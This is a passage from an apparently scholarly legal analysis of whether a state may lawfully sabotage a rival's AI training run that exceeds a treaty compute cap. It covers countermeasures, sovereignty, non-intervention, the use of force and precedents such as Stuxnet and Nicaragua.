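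Chatham House concludes that support for third-party countermeasures is growing, especially in Europe, but that the evidence does not yet establish a right in customary law. Many states have imposed sanctions on Russia, Syria, Belarus and others but have rarely said that the sanctions would be unlawful without a special justification. Some broke no obligation and were therefore retorsion, not countermeasures. A state that sabotaged B's run as a third-party countermeasure would be relying on a rule that China, France and probably Russia reject.

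### Can an ally help an injured state instead?

Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that the present law is unfair to weak states. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, has made this argument since 2019. A small state may have the right to respond to an unlawful cyber operation but lack the means. Supporters draw a comparison with collective self-defence, in which an ally may use force on behalf of the victim of an armed attack. Jackson and Paddeu reject the comparison and find no basis in current law for a state to take countermeasures merely because an injured state has asked it to. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts also thought only an injured state may take countermeasures.

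An ally can still do a lot to help. Suppose A is injured but lacks the skill to interfere with B's run, and D, which never joined the treaty, has that skill. The table applies Jackson and Paddeu's analysis to D's options, assuming that interfering would itself breach an obligation that both A and D owe to B.

| What D does | Is D acting lawfully? |
|---|---|
| Runs its own operation in coordination with A's | No, because D has no justification of its own |
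| Makes an essential contribution to a joint operation | No, because the whole operation may count as D's conduct |
| Carries out the operation for A, at A's request | No, on the prevailing view |
| Lends A a cyber unit under A's exclusive command | Yes, because the unit's conduct is A's and not D's |
| Gives A intelligence, money or software | Probably, if A's countermeasure is lawful |

States rarely give up all control of a cyber or military unit, so D would be more likely to offer intelligence or tools. Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another commit an act that would be wrongful for both of them. If A's countermeasure is valid, there is no wrongful act for D to assist. In its published position, Canada accepts such help, provided that the injured state decides how to respond.

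Jackson and Paddeu question this reasoning. International law tolerates countermeasures rather than encouraging them, and the right to take them comes from the injured state's own relationship to the wrong. They compare the injured state to a mother who diverts a speeding train away from her daughter, killing two other children. Some philosophers would allow her to do this but would not allow a stranger to help her. On that view, A's justification might not extend to D. Little public practice exists to settle the matter.

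D may also share responsibility if A's operation is wrongful, either because B never breached the treaty or because A ignored the limits on countermeasures. Chatham House would hold D responsible only if its help was significant and D was nearly certain that the operation was unlawful, or deliberately ignored evidence that it was. D can be liable for the help itself, too. If D had promised B in a defence agreement to keep certain technical information secret, passing it to A would break that promise, whatever A did with it.

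### What may A, C and D do?

If B's run was large enough to undermine the whole bargain, A and C are both injured states. Either may take countermeasures, subject to the usual conditions, and they may cooperate in any form because each has its own right to act. B promised D nothing, so D has no such right unless the parties meant the treaty to give rights to outsiders or B's conduct also breached some other obligation to D. D can still protest, respond with retorsion or assist A.

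If B owed compliance with the cap only to the group, A and C can demand that B stop, but either could justify sabotage only by relying on the contested right to third-party countermeasures. Assistance from allies would not solve this problem, because a state can assist only an injured state's countermeasure, and no state is injured here.

### How could the treaty settle the matter?

The parties can decide in advance, in the agreement itself, which states may respond to a breach. Under Article 55, a special rule in a treaty prevails over the general rules, and treaties have long used such rules to give more states standing. In 1923 Japan joined a successful case against Germany for barring the steamship *Wimbledon* from the Kiel Canal. Japan had no interest in the voyage, but the Treaty of Versailles allowed it to sue.

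A right to sue does not necessarily include a right to take countermeasures, so an AI treaty should mention both. It could provide that each party's compliance with the cap is a condition of every other party's compliance, and that any run above a stated size injures all of them. A threshold of twice the cap, for example, would exclude small errors. The parties could also agree to keep observing the cap while they respond to a breach, since Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention lets a treaty replace the ordinary rules on suspension.

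The drawback of wide standing is that if a hundred states joined the treaty, a hundred governments could claim a right to interfere with the same data centre, each on its own evidence. The Commission's abandoned proposal of 2000 would have required states to cooperate when several of them took countermeasures in the general interest. An AI treaty could do the same, for instance by requiring a party to consult the others before it acts, but consultation would leave less time to stop B's run.

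## Does sabotage below the level of force break international law at all?

State A needs a legal excuse only if its operation breaks a rule of international law. If spoiling B's training run breaks none, the operation is retorsion. A would then not have to prove a breach or have the standing of an injured state, and it could do the same to State D. B could also respond only with retorsion, whereas it may take countermeasures if the operation is an unexcused wrong.

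Two rules matter most for operations that fall short of force. One protects a state's sovereignty over its territory, and the other prohibits coercive intervention in its affairs.

### What violates sovereignty?

Rule 4 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* prohibits cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, either through their effects on its territory or by interfering with its governmental functions. Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019) describes three levels of effect on territory that the *Manual*'s experts considered. The most serious is physical damage or injury, as in the Stuxnet operation against Iran's uranium centrifuges. The second is loss of function, as when the Shamoon virus left computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco unusable in 2012. The third covers lesser effects, such as slowing a computer or deleting data without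 functional consequences. The experts could not agree on how much loss of function violates sovereignty, or on whether anything less could.

Sabotage of a training run could have effects at any of these levels. Under Canada's 2022 position, quoted in the CCDCOE's *Sovereignty*, an operation violates sovereignty if it does significant harm that forces the victim to repair or replace physical parts. An operation that only forces the victim to reboot its computers or reinstall their operating systems probably doesn't. By that standard, A could halt the run without violating B's sovereignty if the developer can resume from its last checkpoint.

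The hardest case is an operation that ruins the model but leaves every machine in working order. Germany accepts that substantial impairments of software may be enough for a violation. Canada looks for significant harm similar to that caused by physical damage. B would argue that its data centre had failed at the one task that mattered, and A would reply that the computers worked as well as before.

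The size of the financial loss might affect the answer. A run at a hundred times the cap would use about $200 million of computing, compared with about $2 million for a run at the cap. The European Union considers economic loss when deciding whether a cyberattack is serious enough for sanctions, although it did not write those criteria to define sovereignty.

No damage is necessary if the operation seriously disrupts a governmental function. Canada's examples include national defence, elections and tax collection. Commercial AI training would not normally qualify, but training at a defence laboratory might, and that is also the training that A can most easily attribute to B.

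### Is sovereignty a rule at all?

The United Kingdom thinks that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules and not a rule that a state can break. It said in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) that sovereignty is not a sufficient basis for any prohibition on cyber conduct beyond non-intervention. Kurosaki still gives this as the British view in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026).

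Most states that have taken a position, including Brazil and Finland, say that a violation of sovereignty is a wrongful act in itself. ComplexDiscovery reports that most NATO members with a published view also treat sovereignty as a rule, while Britain, which does not, has only some support from the United States. The members that accept the rule would generally find a violation if the harm was substantial and none if it was negligible, and would judge the cases in between individually.

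In 2021 the United States said that a remote operation on computers in another country is not unlawful in itself, especially if it has little or no effect there. It added that some operations short of force or intervention could still violate international law, but did not say which. Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, argues that this ambiguity keeps American intelligence and military agencies free to operate in foreign networks.

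France and the African Union take the strictest view, that any unauthorised access violates sovereignty. In its 2021 position, China treats sovereignty as legally binding and lists "unauthorized penetration into the network systems" of another state among the possible violations. The same sentence also mentions disruption and damage, so it is unclear whether China considers penetration alone a violation.

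The table applies three of these views to A's operation, assuming that it falls short of force.

| Effect of A's operation | France and the African Union | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies records of the run and changes nothing | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Stops the run until the developer reboots | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Unlawful only if it is a coercive intervention |
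| Makes the developer replace parts | Unlawful | Unlawful if the harm is significant | Unlawful only if it is a coercive intervention |
| Ruins the model but not the machines | Unlawful | Unclear | Unlawful only if it is a coercive intervention |

The views in both outer columns face difficulties. Chatham House notes that intelligence agencies enter foreign networks so routinely that, on the strictest view, states would be violating each other's sovereignty all the time. Each violation could also give the victim a right to take countermeasures, which increases the risk of escalation. Chatham House also finds the British view hard to reconcile with international judgments. Britain lost on this point in *Corfu Channel* over its minesweeping, although that case involved warships and not remote access.

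The middle view has the most support among Western states, but it gives A no clear threshold for when sabotage becomes unlawful. Ruining a large training run would probably violate B's sovereignty, while interrupting it for a few hours might not.

### When does interference become intervention?

Even the United Kingdom accepts the rule against intervention, which appears as Rule 66 in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion and concerns a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Lawyers call these matters the *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain.

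States have not agreed on a definition of coercion. Norway and the Netherlands, whose positions appear in the CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, define it as compelling a state to do something, or refrain from something, against its will. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought coercion required an effort designed to influence outcomes or conduct in a matter reserved to the state. A few thought that depriving the state of control over the matter was enough. The British attorney general moved towards that wider view in 2022, arguing that an operation may be coercive even if nobody can identify a particular decision that it forced or prevented. A wide definition suits Britain because the country does not recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty.

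Willmer (2023), in *Does Digitalization Reshape the Principle of Non-Intervention?*, suggests that some states and scholars emphasise sovereignty partly to avoid the argument about coercion. He doubts this helps, because sovereignty is just as poorly defined.

Suppose A secretly spoils the run and the developer blames a technical fault. On the narrow view, this may not be coercion, since B's government has not changed its conduct under pressure. On the wider view, A may have deprived B of control over its AI policy, at least if the run was part of a government programme. This is harder to argue if the run was an ordinary company's project. However, Switzerland says that paralysing a company of systemic importance could amount to economic coercion, and a country's leading AI developer might be such a company.

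If A instead tells B that the sabotage will continue until B enforces the cap, the coercion is obvious. But the purpose of a countermeasure is to make the other state comply, so the more clearly A pursues that purpose, the more its operation resembles an intervention. Under Ireland's 2023 position, lawful countermeasures are not unlawful interventions, so A would have to show that its operation met all the conditions for a countermeasure.

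### Is AI policy still B's own business after it signs?

Without a treaty, B can decide how large its training runs are. In *Nicaragua* the Court held that only rules a state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise, can limit its armaments, and the same seems to apply to AI models. Lawyers could disagree about what happens once B accepts a cap.

One argument is that B gives up its free choice about runs above the cap. Ziegler (2013), in *Domaine Réservé*, defines the reserved domain as the areas in which a state is free from international obligations, so it shrinks as the state signs treaties. The leading authority is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1923 *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*. Britain had objected to French decrees that gave French nationality to some British subjects in North Africa, and France replied that nationality was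 a domestic matter. The Court agreed in principle, but said that whether a matter is purely domestic is an "essentially relative" question. It held that this dispute was not, because it involved France's treaty obligations.

On this argument, B loses protection only for what it promised, and only against the states it made that promise to. Runs below the cap would still be B's own business, and a run of any size would still be B's own business as far as D is concerned.

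The opposing argument is that a promise to limit training is not a promise to submit to coercion. Under Costa Rica's 2023 position, a state's basic political and economic choices are protected "irrespective of a State's new undertakings under international law". *Nicaragua* also partly supports B. The Court accepted that a state could bind itself on a domestic matter such as holding free elections, but denied that the United States could insist that Nicaragua fulfil a pledge it had made to the Organization of American States. A could answer that B made its promise to A directly. B could also point out that the conditions on countermeasures would mean little if states could coerce any treaty violator without meeting them.

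The first argument is stronger for the forbidden run itself. B was not free to exceed the cap, so stopping the run takes away no choice that international law left to B. But A would still be intervening if it crippled the company's permitted work or used the sabotage to force a change in B's wider economic policy. The conditions on countermeasures also still matter, because the sovereignty rule protects B's territory whatever the subject of the dispute. On the majority view, A would therefore usually still need an excuse for a harmful operation.

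### Could limited sabotage be lawful without any treaty?

Two American law professors, Corn and Jensen (2023), have made the best-known case that such sabotage could be lawful. In *"Attacking" Big Data*, they considered whether the United States could lawfully hinder China's AI development by corrupting the data it depends on or cutting off access to that data. They concluded that carefully designed operations might cross no legal threshold, though they did not recommend any.

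In their summary for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Corn and Jensen argue that corrupting data is unlikely to amount to force. Whether it is coercive, they say, depends mainly on the intended outcome and little on whether the data is public or private. An operation meant to dictate China's decisions, or to deprive it of a protected prerogative, might be an unlawful intervention, but one meant only to impede research might not be. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and compare it to espionage in this respect.

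They also cite a long history of peacetime sabotage, including Germany's destruction of war supplies in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. This shows that states commit sabotage, but not that they have a right to. Kurosaki recalls the Court's reasoning in *Nicaragua* that a breach does not weaken a customary rule unless the state claims its conduct is lawful. States that commit sabotage usually deny involvement, so their conduct leaves the rule intact.

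The majority view of sovereignty is a bigger obstacle. Corn and Jensen's conclusion is safest if, as Britain believes, sovereignty is not a separate rule. If Canada and Germany are right, the conclusion holds only when the harmful effects are small, and sabotage with small effects would do little to slow a national AI programme. The main exception would be an operation that did lasting damage to a model without causing what legally counts as a loss of function. Under the French and African view, A would break the law as soon as it entered the network.

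### Do states now want more protection for their own AI?

Kurosaki argues that governments increasingly have an interest in taking the strict view of sovereignty. By January 2026, more than 50 countries had nearly 130 national projects between them to build AI that did not depend on foreign control. Britain calls its AI computing facilities "critical strategic assets". Governments that sign the Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative with 24 signatories by July 2026, promise to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control".

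Rules based on harmful effects protect model weights and training data poorly. A thief who copies weights leaves the original working normally. If a saboteur corrupts training data, the developer may not notice for months or years, and until then its government may be unable to prove any loss of function. A rule against unauthorised access would protect both from the start. Kurosaki concludes that customary law appears to be moving towards such a rule, and that countries that have resisted it may need it to protect their own AI industries.

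The prediction is plausible but uncertain. A declaration about protecting technology does not state what international law requires, and Kurosaki accepts that domestic legislation does not either. Governments can also want their own data centres protected while keeping the freedom to enter everyone else's, as the United States has done for years.

Even so, the argument shows a drawback of Corn and Jensen's position. If the United States maintained that limited sabotage of Chinese training data broke no rule, it could hardly call the same operation unlawful when China carried it out against an American developer. The United States would then have no wrongful act to justify countermeasures.

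### What does a breach of the treaty change?

Corn and Jensen also asked whether China's AI research could itself be a legal wrong against the United States, which might have allowed countermeasures. They found that in most cases the research would not be a prohibited intervention. A countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrong, so if the United States sabotaged lawful research and a court found a violation of Chinese sovereignty, the United States could not defend the operation as a countermeasure. State A would be in the same position if it sabotaged a run in State D.

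If B breaches the cap, it commits the prior wrong that A needs to justify a countermeasure. A can still argue that its operation broke no rule, but it can also argue that any violation of B's sovereignty was a lawful countermeasure. That second argument covers only obligations A owes to B. If B's company trained the model on rented computers in D, sabotaging them might also violate D's sovereignty, and B's breach would not excuse that.

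A may prefer to rely on B's breach even if it believes it needs no excuse. A state that claims a general right to sabotage foreign training runs invites others to sabotage its own, including runs that comply with the treaty. By invoking B's breach, A claims only a right to act against a state that has broken the treaty.

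## When does sabotage of AI development become a use of force?

State B's breach of the treaty can excuse State A for violating B's sovereignty but not for using force, however serious the breach. Under Article 50(1)(a) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a countermeasure may not affect the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force. If A's sabotage amounts to force, it is lawful only with B's consent, authorisation from the Security Council or a valid claim of self-defence, which requires an armed attack.

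If the sabotage is a use of force, B also has more ways to respond. Most states think B may reply with force only if the sabotage was grave enough to be an armed attack. But according to CCDCOE's *Self defence*, the United States consistently argues that any illegal use of force triggers the right of self-defence. A state that destroyed chips in an American data centre might therefore face a forcible response, limited only by necessity and proportionality.

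### What does the UN Charter prohibit?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Customary law contains the same prohibition, which lawyers often describe as a peremptory norm.

The Charter does not define force. In 1945 its drafters rejected a proposal to include economic coercion, and states again declined to do so when they negotiated the General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations. A could therefore cut off B's supply of advanced chips without using force, even if the embargo set back B's AI industry more than any sabotage would.

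The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon. They still apply if State A acts through an intelligence agency or a contractor instead of its army, as long as the conduct is attributable to A. They also apply if a private company owns the data centre, because it is still on State B's territory.

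Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force. A state may threaten to do what it could lawfully do, so A may warn B of sanctions or non-forcible countermeasures. But if A announced that it would destroy B's chips unless the run stopped, the announcement would be unlawful even if A never acted on it. Finland holds that a threat of cyberattack counts only if it is sufficiently precise and directed at another state. Building the capability is not a threat. The ban on threats is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the form of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described, because a government that told a particular rival it would strike that rival's data centres could already be breaking the Charter.

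### How do lawyers judge scale and effects?

In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice held that the United States had used force by arming and training the contra rebels, but not by merely funding them. The Court also introduced the phrase "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident". The *Tallinn Manual* borrowed the phrase for the lower threshold of a use of force. Under Rule 69 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one.

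CCDCOE's *Use of force* lists Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden among the states that take this approach. The approach is easy to apply when sabotage causes the kind of damage a bomb would. For harder cases, the *Manual* lists eight factors, based on a method that Michael Schmitt proposed in 1999. The *Manual*'s experts offered them as a guide to how governments would probably react, not as legal criteria.

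| Factor | What it asks | Sabotage of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is the harm, and how important is the interest affected? | Anything from a few lost hours to wrecked machines |
| Immediacy | How soon do the effects appear? | At once if the run stops, but perhaps months later if the damage is hidden |
| Directness | How closely does the harm follow from the act? | Closely for lost weights, less so for a fall in the developer's share price |
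| Invasiveness | How secure was the system that the operation entered? | Probably high, if the developer guards its weights well |
| Measurability | Can anyone put a figure on the harm? | Usually, in lost computing time or broken chips |
| Military character | Were armed forces involved, as attacker or target? | Stronger if the run is at a defence laboratory |
| State involvement | How close is the state to the operation? | Very close if A's own agencies carry it out |
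| Presumptive legality | Does the law generally allow acts of this kind? | It does not prohibit spying as such, but destroying property is different |

Severity is the most important factor. Non-trivial physical harm to people or property is enough on its own to make an operation a use of force, and mere inconvenience never is. The other factors matter mainly between those extremes. For example, the experts thought that a highly invasive operation that only made a service temporarily unavailable was unlikely to be a use of force, whereas some states might call an operation that crippled an economy a use of force.

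The Netherlands endorses the factors as useful indications, and Norway's position repeats most of them. Denmark also finds them useful but notes that few states have endorsed them publicly.

The main objection is that the list is too vague to guide anyone. It doesn't weight the factors, and it is open-ended, since the experts thought states might also consider the political climate, the attacker's record and the nature of the target. Two competent lawyers could therefore disagree about the same operation. Some of the factors also fit AI badly. Secretly corrupting a model might do more lasting harm than a visible shutdown, yet it would look less like force because its effects would appear more slowly and be harder to measure.

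Schmitt, who devised the method of weighing factors case by case, concedes in *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations* (2014) that it will sometimes leave uncertain whether an operation was a use of force and so could not be a countermeasure. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, criticized the *Manual* more broadly. He told The Washington Times (2013) that it was "way ahead of practice", because there had been too little conflict in cyberspace for states to develop rules. Many governments have published positions since then, but Brazil said in 2021 that no state had ever claimed that a cyberattack violated the ban on force.

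A also cannot settle the matter with a favourable opinion from its own lawyers. The US Defense Department said in 2020 that even if an operation is not a use of force, the state it targets may disagree.

### What happened with Stuxnet?

The closest precedent for sabotaging an AI project is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the form needed for reactor fuel or weapons. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this type often broke, but not usually in such numbers, and the paper concludes that Stuxnet could have been responsible.

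According to a press account reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the damage came later, when the last of a series of attacks in 2010 temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then in operation. The same account attributed the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel. Neither government had admitted developing it when the *Tallinn Manual* first appeared in 2013. International inspectors also reported an unexplained halt to enrichment in November 2010. In *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked whether Stuxnet was the cause but did not settle the question.

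By some estimates, Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by up to two years. But a later study by the institute where Albright worked, quoted in the Iran Times, found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium.

Schmitt told The Washington Times that the *Manual*'s experts all agreed that Stuxnet was an act of force, since it had destroyed equipment. They disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. Some thought the damage was serious enough to make it one, unless the attackers could justify it as self-defence against an attack that was about to happen. These views come from the 2013 edition, but Jensen writes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an article on the second edition, that the new text kept the substance of the old one with slight changes.

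As of 2024, no state had asserted that Stuxnet was a use of force, according to Corn and Jensen's summary for the Lieber Institute. This silence does not show that states thought it lawful, because Iran had reason to play down the damage and other governments may have welcomed the delay to Iran's nuclear program. Israel's own 2020 position also weighs against that inference. It accepts that a cyber operation can be a use of force if the attacker expects it to cause physical damage that would count as force if caused by a conventional weapon.

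The precedent weakens A's case. The Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006, so the centrifuges were running in breach of a binding obligation, much as B's chips would be. The experts still classified the operation as a use of force, because the test concerns the harm done, not whether the target was entitled to operate.

### Can sabotage be force if it breaks nothing?

States broadly agree that a cyber operation can be a use of force if it causes death, injury or significant physical damage. They have not agreed on whether an operation that causes none of these can also qualify.

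The United States and Israel stay closest to a test based on physical effects. In 2021 the United States compared the physical consequences of a cyber operation with those of a bomb or missile, although it also said that context, target and intent matter. Israel says there may be room to examine whether operations without physical damage could qualify as a use of force. Estonia's example of force is an operation against critical infrastructure that causes serious damage, injury or death.

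Several other European states go further. Norway says that sabotage of a power grid, a telecommunications network or the banking system may be force if it severely disrupts the state or destabilises the economy. Ireland would include a significant loss of function in critical infrastructure, and Denmark gives the example of a financial system failure that causes significant economic damage. The Netherlands and France are more tentative. The Dutch government says it "cannot be ruled out" that an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact is force, and France does not exclude operations without physical effects. Italy calls the question controversial but sees an argument for including the interruption of essential services, because modern societies rely heavily on computers. ComplexDiscovery reports that many NATO members would take severe economic harm into account.

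These governments have mostly said that such an operation *may* be force, and states have been reluctant to apply the idea to real events. The CCDCOE found that, as of 2022, no victim of a non-destructive operation against critical infrastructure had called it a use of force. These victims include Ukraine, where hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers for several hours in 2015.

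Even the wider view may not cover a ruined training run. Norway, Ireland and Denmark are concerned with services that people already depend on, such as electricity and banking. Nobody depends on an unfinished model yet, so B would lose only a future benefit. The financial loss would probably also be too small. A run at a hundred times the cap uses $200 million of computing, which is little for a large national economy.

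B could point to the wider economic consequences, for instance if the failed run caused a stock market crash. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts disagreed about whether a cyber operation against the New York Stock Exchange that made the market crash would be an armed attack. Some did not accept that financial loss was damage, while others thought the catastrophic effects were enough. B's case would be weaker, because a crash caused by investors' reaction to a failed training run would be a less direct result of the sabotage.

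B would have a better argument if the model was meant for its armed forces. France says that penetrating military systems to compromise French defence capabilities could be a use of force, and Poland lists deactivating a missile defence system as an example. But both seem to have existing defences in mind, and it is unclear whether they would say the same of a system still in development.

### Which effects on a training run would count as force?

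The table applies the test to five possible results of A's operation. Each row assumes that nothing worse happens, such as a failure at a hospital that uses the same data centre.

| Effect | Is it force? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The run pauses for a few days | No | Clear |
| The weights are lost, but a recent checkpoint survives | No | Clear |
| Every copy of the weights is lost, but the machines still work | Probably not | Disputed |
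| A large number of chips are destroyed | Yes | Clear |
| A region loses electricity | Yes, if people die or equipment is badly damaged; otherwise it depends on how severe the failure is | Clear in the first case, disputed in the second |

Pausing a training run causes little harm. If a run on a thousand chips stops for three days, the developer loses 72,000 chip-hours, worth about $216,000 at the rental price of $3 per hour assumed earlier. The loss may be smaller still if the sabotage deletes the weights but a checkpoint survives. A developer that saves a checkpoint every day would lose at most 24,000 chip-hours, or about $72,000. Neither result would count as force under any of the national positions described above, although both could still violate B's sovereignty on the stricter views. Whether the damage can be reversed matters separately, as a condition on countermeasures.

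The hardest case is the loss of every copy of the weights. B would argue that A had permanently destroyed the most valuable thing in the building, and that destroying objects is force. It could cite Norway's view that a cyber operation leading to the destruction of Covid-19 vaccine stockpiles may be force. A would answer that vaccines are physical and people need them urgently, whereas weights are data. ComplexDiscovery notes that states have also not settled whether data can be an object of attack under the law of armed conflict.

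A has the better argument under present law. The machines would still work, no essential service would have failed, and no state has yet described a comparable loss of data as force. But this could change as governments come to depend on AI. Australia's position, in the United Nations compendium, already counts serious damage to the functioning of objects or critical infrastructure, and B might argue that a data centre that loses its model has suffered such damage. To be confident of staying below the threshold, A would have to leave B a usable copy of the model.

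Destroying chips is a much clearer case of force because chips, like centrifuges, are physical machines. The only real doubt is over trivial damage, since chips fail regularly in large data centres and the loss of two or three might not count. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, destroying a thousand would cost the owner $30 million, which is hard to call trivial. No government has published a figure for the threshold.

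The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* gives disruption of an electric grid as an example of the physical damage to which the law applies most clearly, but the reaction to the Ukrainian case shows that this is too simple for a brief blackout. A long regional failure would be different, because deaths in hospitals and damage to industrial equipment are foreseeable. Australia counts indirect consequences that the attacker intended or could reasonably expect, so A could not excuse such deaths by saying it was only trying to stop a training run.

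A may also misjudge what its operation will do, because it knows less about B's data centre than the developer does, so an operation designed to stay just below the threshold could cross it. On the Australian approach, the operation might still not count as a use of force if the destruction of chips was neither intended nor reasonably foreseeable. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts were stricter when they discussed armed attacks, and held that only scale and effects matter, not intention.

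A also might not be able to avoid the rule by dividing a large operation into small ones. The experts agreed that related incidents by the same attacker can together amount to an armed attack, and the same reasoning could apply to force. This would matter more if A destroyed a few chips every week than if it repeatedly paused the run, since the pauses would together cause only lost time.

### Can a countermeasure involve limited force?

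A minority of lawyers would allow some forcible countermeasures. Their best-known authority is Judge Bruno Simma's separate opinion in *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case that Iran brought after the United States destroyed Iranian oil installations in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. Simma argued that a state could defend itself against hostile military action that fell short of an armed attack. The response would have to be more limited than ordinary self-defence and meet particularly strict conditions of necessity, proportionality and immediacy, and the state's allies could not join in. A minority of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts favoured this approach, but all the experts agreed that a countermeasure could never reach the level of an armed attack.

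Simma was responding to a difficulty created by *Nicaragua*. If only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, as the Court held in that case, a state that suffers a lesser use of force may not use any force in reply. Schmitt calls this result paradoxical. The United States avoids this problem by treating any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

Current law does not support Simma's view. Article 50 makes no exception for limited force. States once used "reprisals" for both forcible and non-forcible measures, but in the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations the General Assembly proclaimed a duty to refrain from reprisals involving force. The International Law Commission cites the Declaration in support of Article 50, along with *Corfu Channel*, *Nicaragua* and seven Security Council resolutions. In one of these, from 1964, the Council condemned reprisals after Britain bombed a fort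 in Yemen. Australia says expressly that countermeasures in cyberspace cannot amount to a use of force.

In 2007, the tribunal in an arbitration between Guyana and Suriname applied the ban to facts rather like A's. Guyana had licensed a company to drill for oil in waters that Suriname also claimed. In 2000, the crews of Surinamese patrol boats ordered the company's rig to leave within twelve hours or face the consequences, and it left. Suriname argued that its conduct, if otherwise unlawful, was a lawful countermeasure against unauthorised drilling. The tribunal held that the order was a threat of force and that countermeasures may not involve force. Suriname had not damaged anything, and its target was a private company whose work it considered illegal.

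Even if Simma was right, his exception would not help A, because it allows a state to answer force with limited force, and training a model is not a use of force, however large the model. Corn and Jensen reached the same conclusion about China's AI development. The exception would help B more. If A destroyed some of B's chips, B could claim a right to use limited force against A, even if the damage was too small to be an armed attack.

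## What conditions must a cyber countermeasure meet, and can they be met in time?

Even if State A's sabotage stays below the level of force, it must meet other conditions to be a lawful countermeasure. The International Law Commission set these out in Articles 49 to 53 of the Articles on State Responsibility, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies similar conditions to cyber operations. Rule 20 requires a prior breach, Rule 21 allows countermeasures only to induce compliance, and Rule 22 lists obligations a state must still respect, including fundamental human rights. If A's operation violated the right to life, for instance, B's breach would not excuse it.

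Some governments doubt that all these conditions are binding custom. According to the Chatham House paper discussed earlier, *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024), the United States accepted necessity and proportionality during the drafting but called the other conditions "far from clear". Singapore wanted the Commission to leave some of them out. The doubts mostly concern the procedural conditions, which are also the ones that could delay A.

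### May A act before the breach?

A countermeasure must respond to a breach that has already happened. If the cap is B's only relevant obligation, A may not sabotage a run that has reached 90 per cent of the cap, even if A is certain that the company will continue. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2024) report in *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* that the Chinese and European lawyers in their group agreed that a state may not take countermeasures in anticipation of a breach, even an imminent one.

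Austria's 2024 position is the only one in the CCDCOE's collection of national positions that expressly excludes measures before a breach. It covers preparation as well as sabotage, so a state may not use the law of state responsibility to excuse planting a "logic bomb" (hidden code that does damage later) in a foreign network before any wrongful act. This does not make all preparation unlawful, however. A state that shares Britain's view of sovereignty might think that quietly entering a network needs no excuse.

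Germany holds that a state may scout a foreign network to plan a countermeasure and judge its side effects, but only if the scouting itself meets the conditions for countermeasures. On that view, A would have to wait for the breach before scouting, at least if the scouting would otherwise be unlawful.

A series of linked acts may count as one continuing breach, which would let A respond before the next act. Britain has suggested this for cyber operations that start and stop almost instantly. Dias would ask whether the same state is responsible for all the acts and how closely they are connected in time and cause. Several forbidden training runs that together produced one model might qualify, but two unrelated runs six months apart probably would not.

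A could also act earlier if B had broken a duty to report large runs in advance, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But A could then aim only to make B report the run and accept monitoring. If B did both while the run was still below the cap, A would have to stop.

### Does stopping the run induce B to comply?

Under Article 49(1), A may take countermeasures only "in order to induce" B to meet the obligations that follow from its breach, which are to end the breach if it is continuing and to make reparation. If A freezes the assets of B's government until B orders the company to stop, A is plainly inducing B to comply, because the decision remains B's. If A itself stops the run, it no longer needs B to decide anything. Lawyers call this direct action and disagree about whether it can be a countermeasure.

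The argument against it draws on a trade dispute. Mexico taxed soft drinks that contained sweeteners other than cane sugar, and defended the tax as a response to American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement. It relied on an exception in world trade law for measures necessary "to secure compliance" with laws or regulations. In 2005 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel rejected this defence, reading "secure compliance" as "enforce compliance", which a government does within its own legal system and not against another state. In support, the panel noted that the International Law Commission had written of inducing compliance, not enforcing it. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the panel's conclusion in 2006.

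If inducing compliance differs from enforcing it, shutting down a foreign training run looks more like enforcement than like an injured state applying pressure. But the ruling is weak authority on sabotage. The panel was interpreting a clause in a trade treaty, and the measure before it was a tax, which is indirect pressure. The panel therefore had no reason to decide whether direct action can be a countermeasure.

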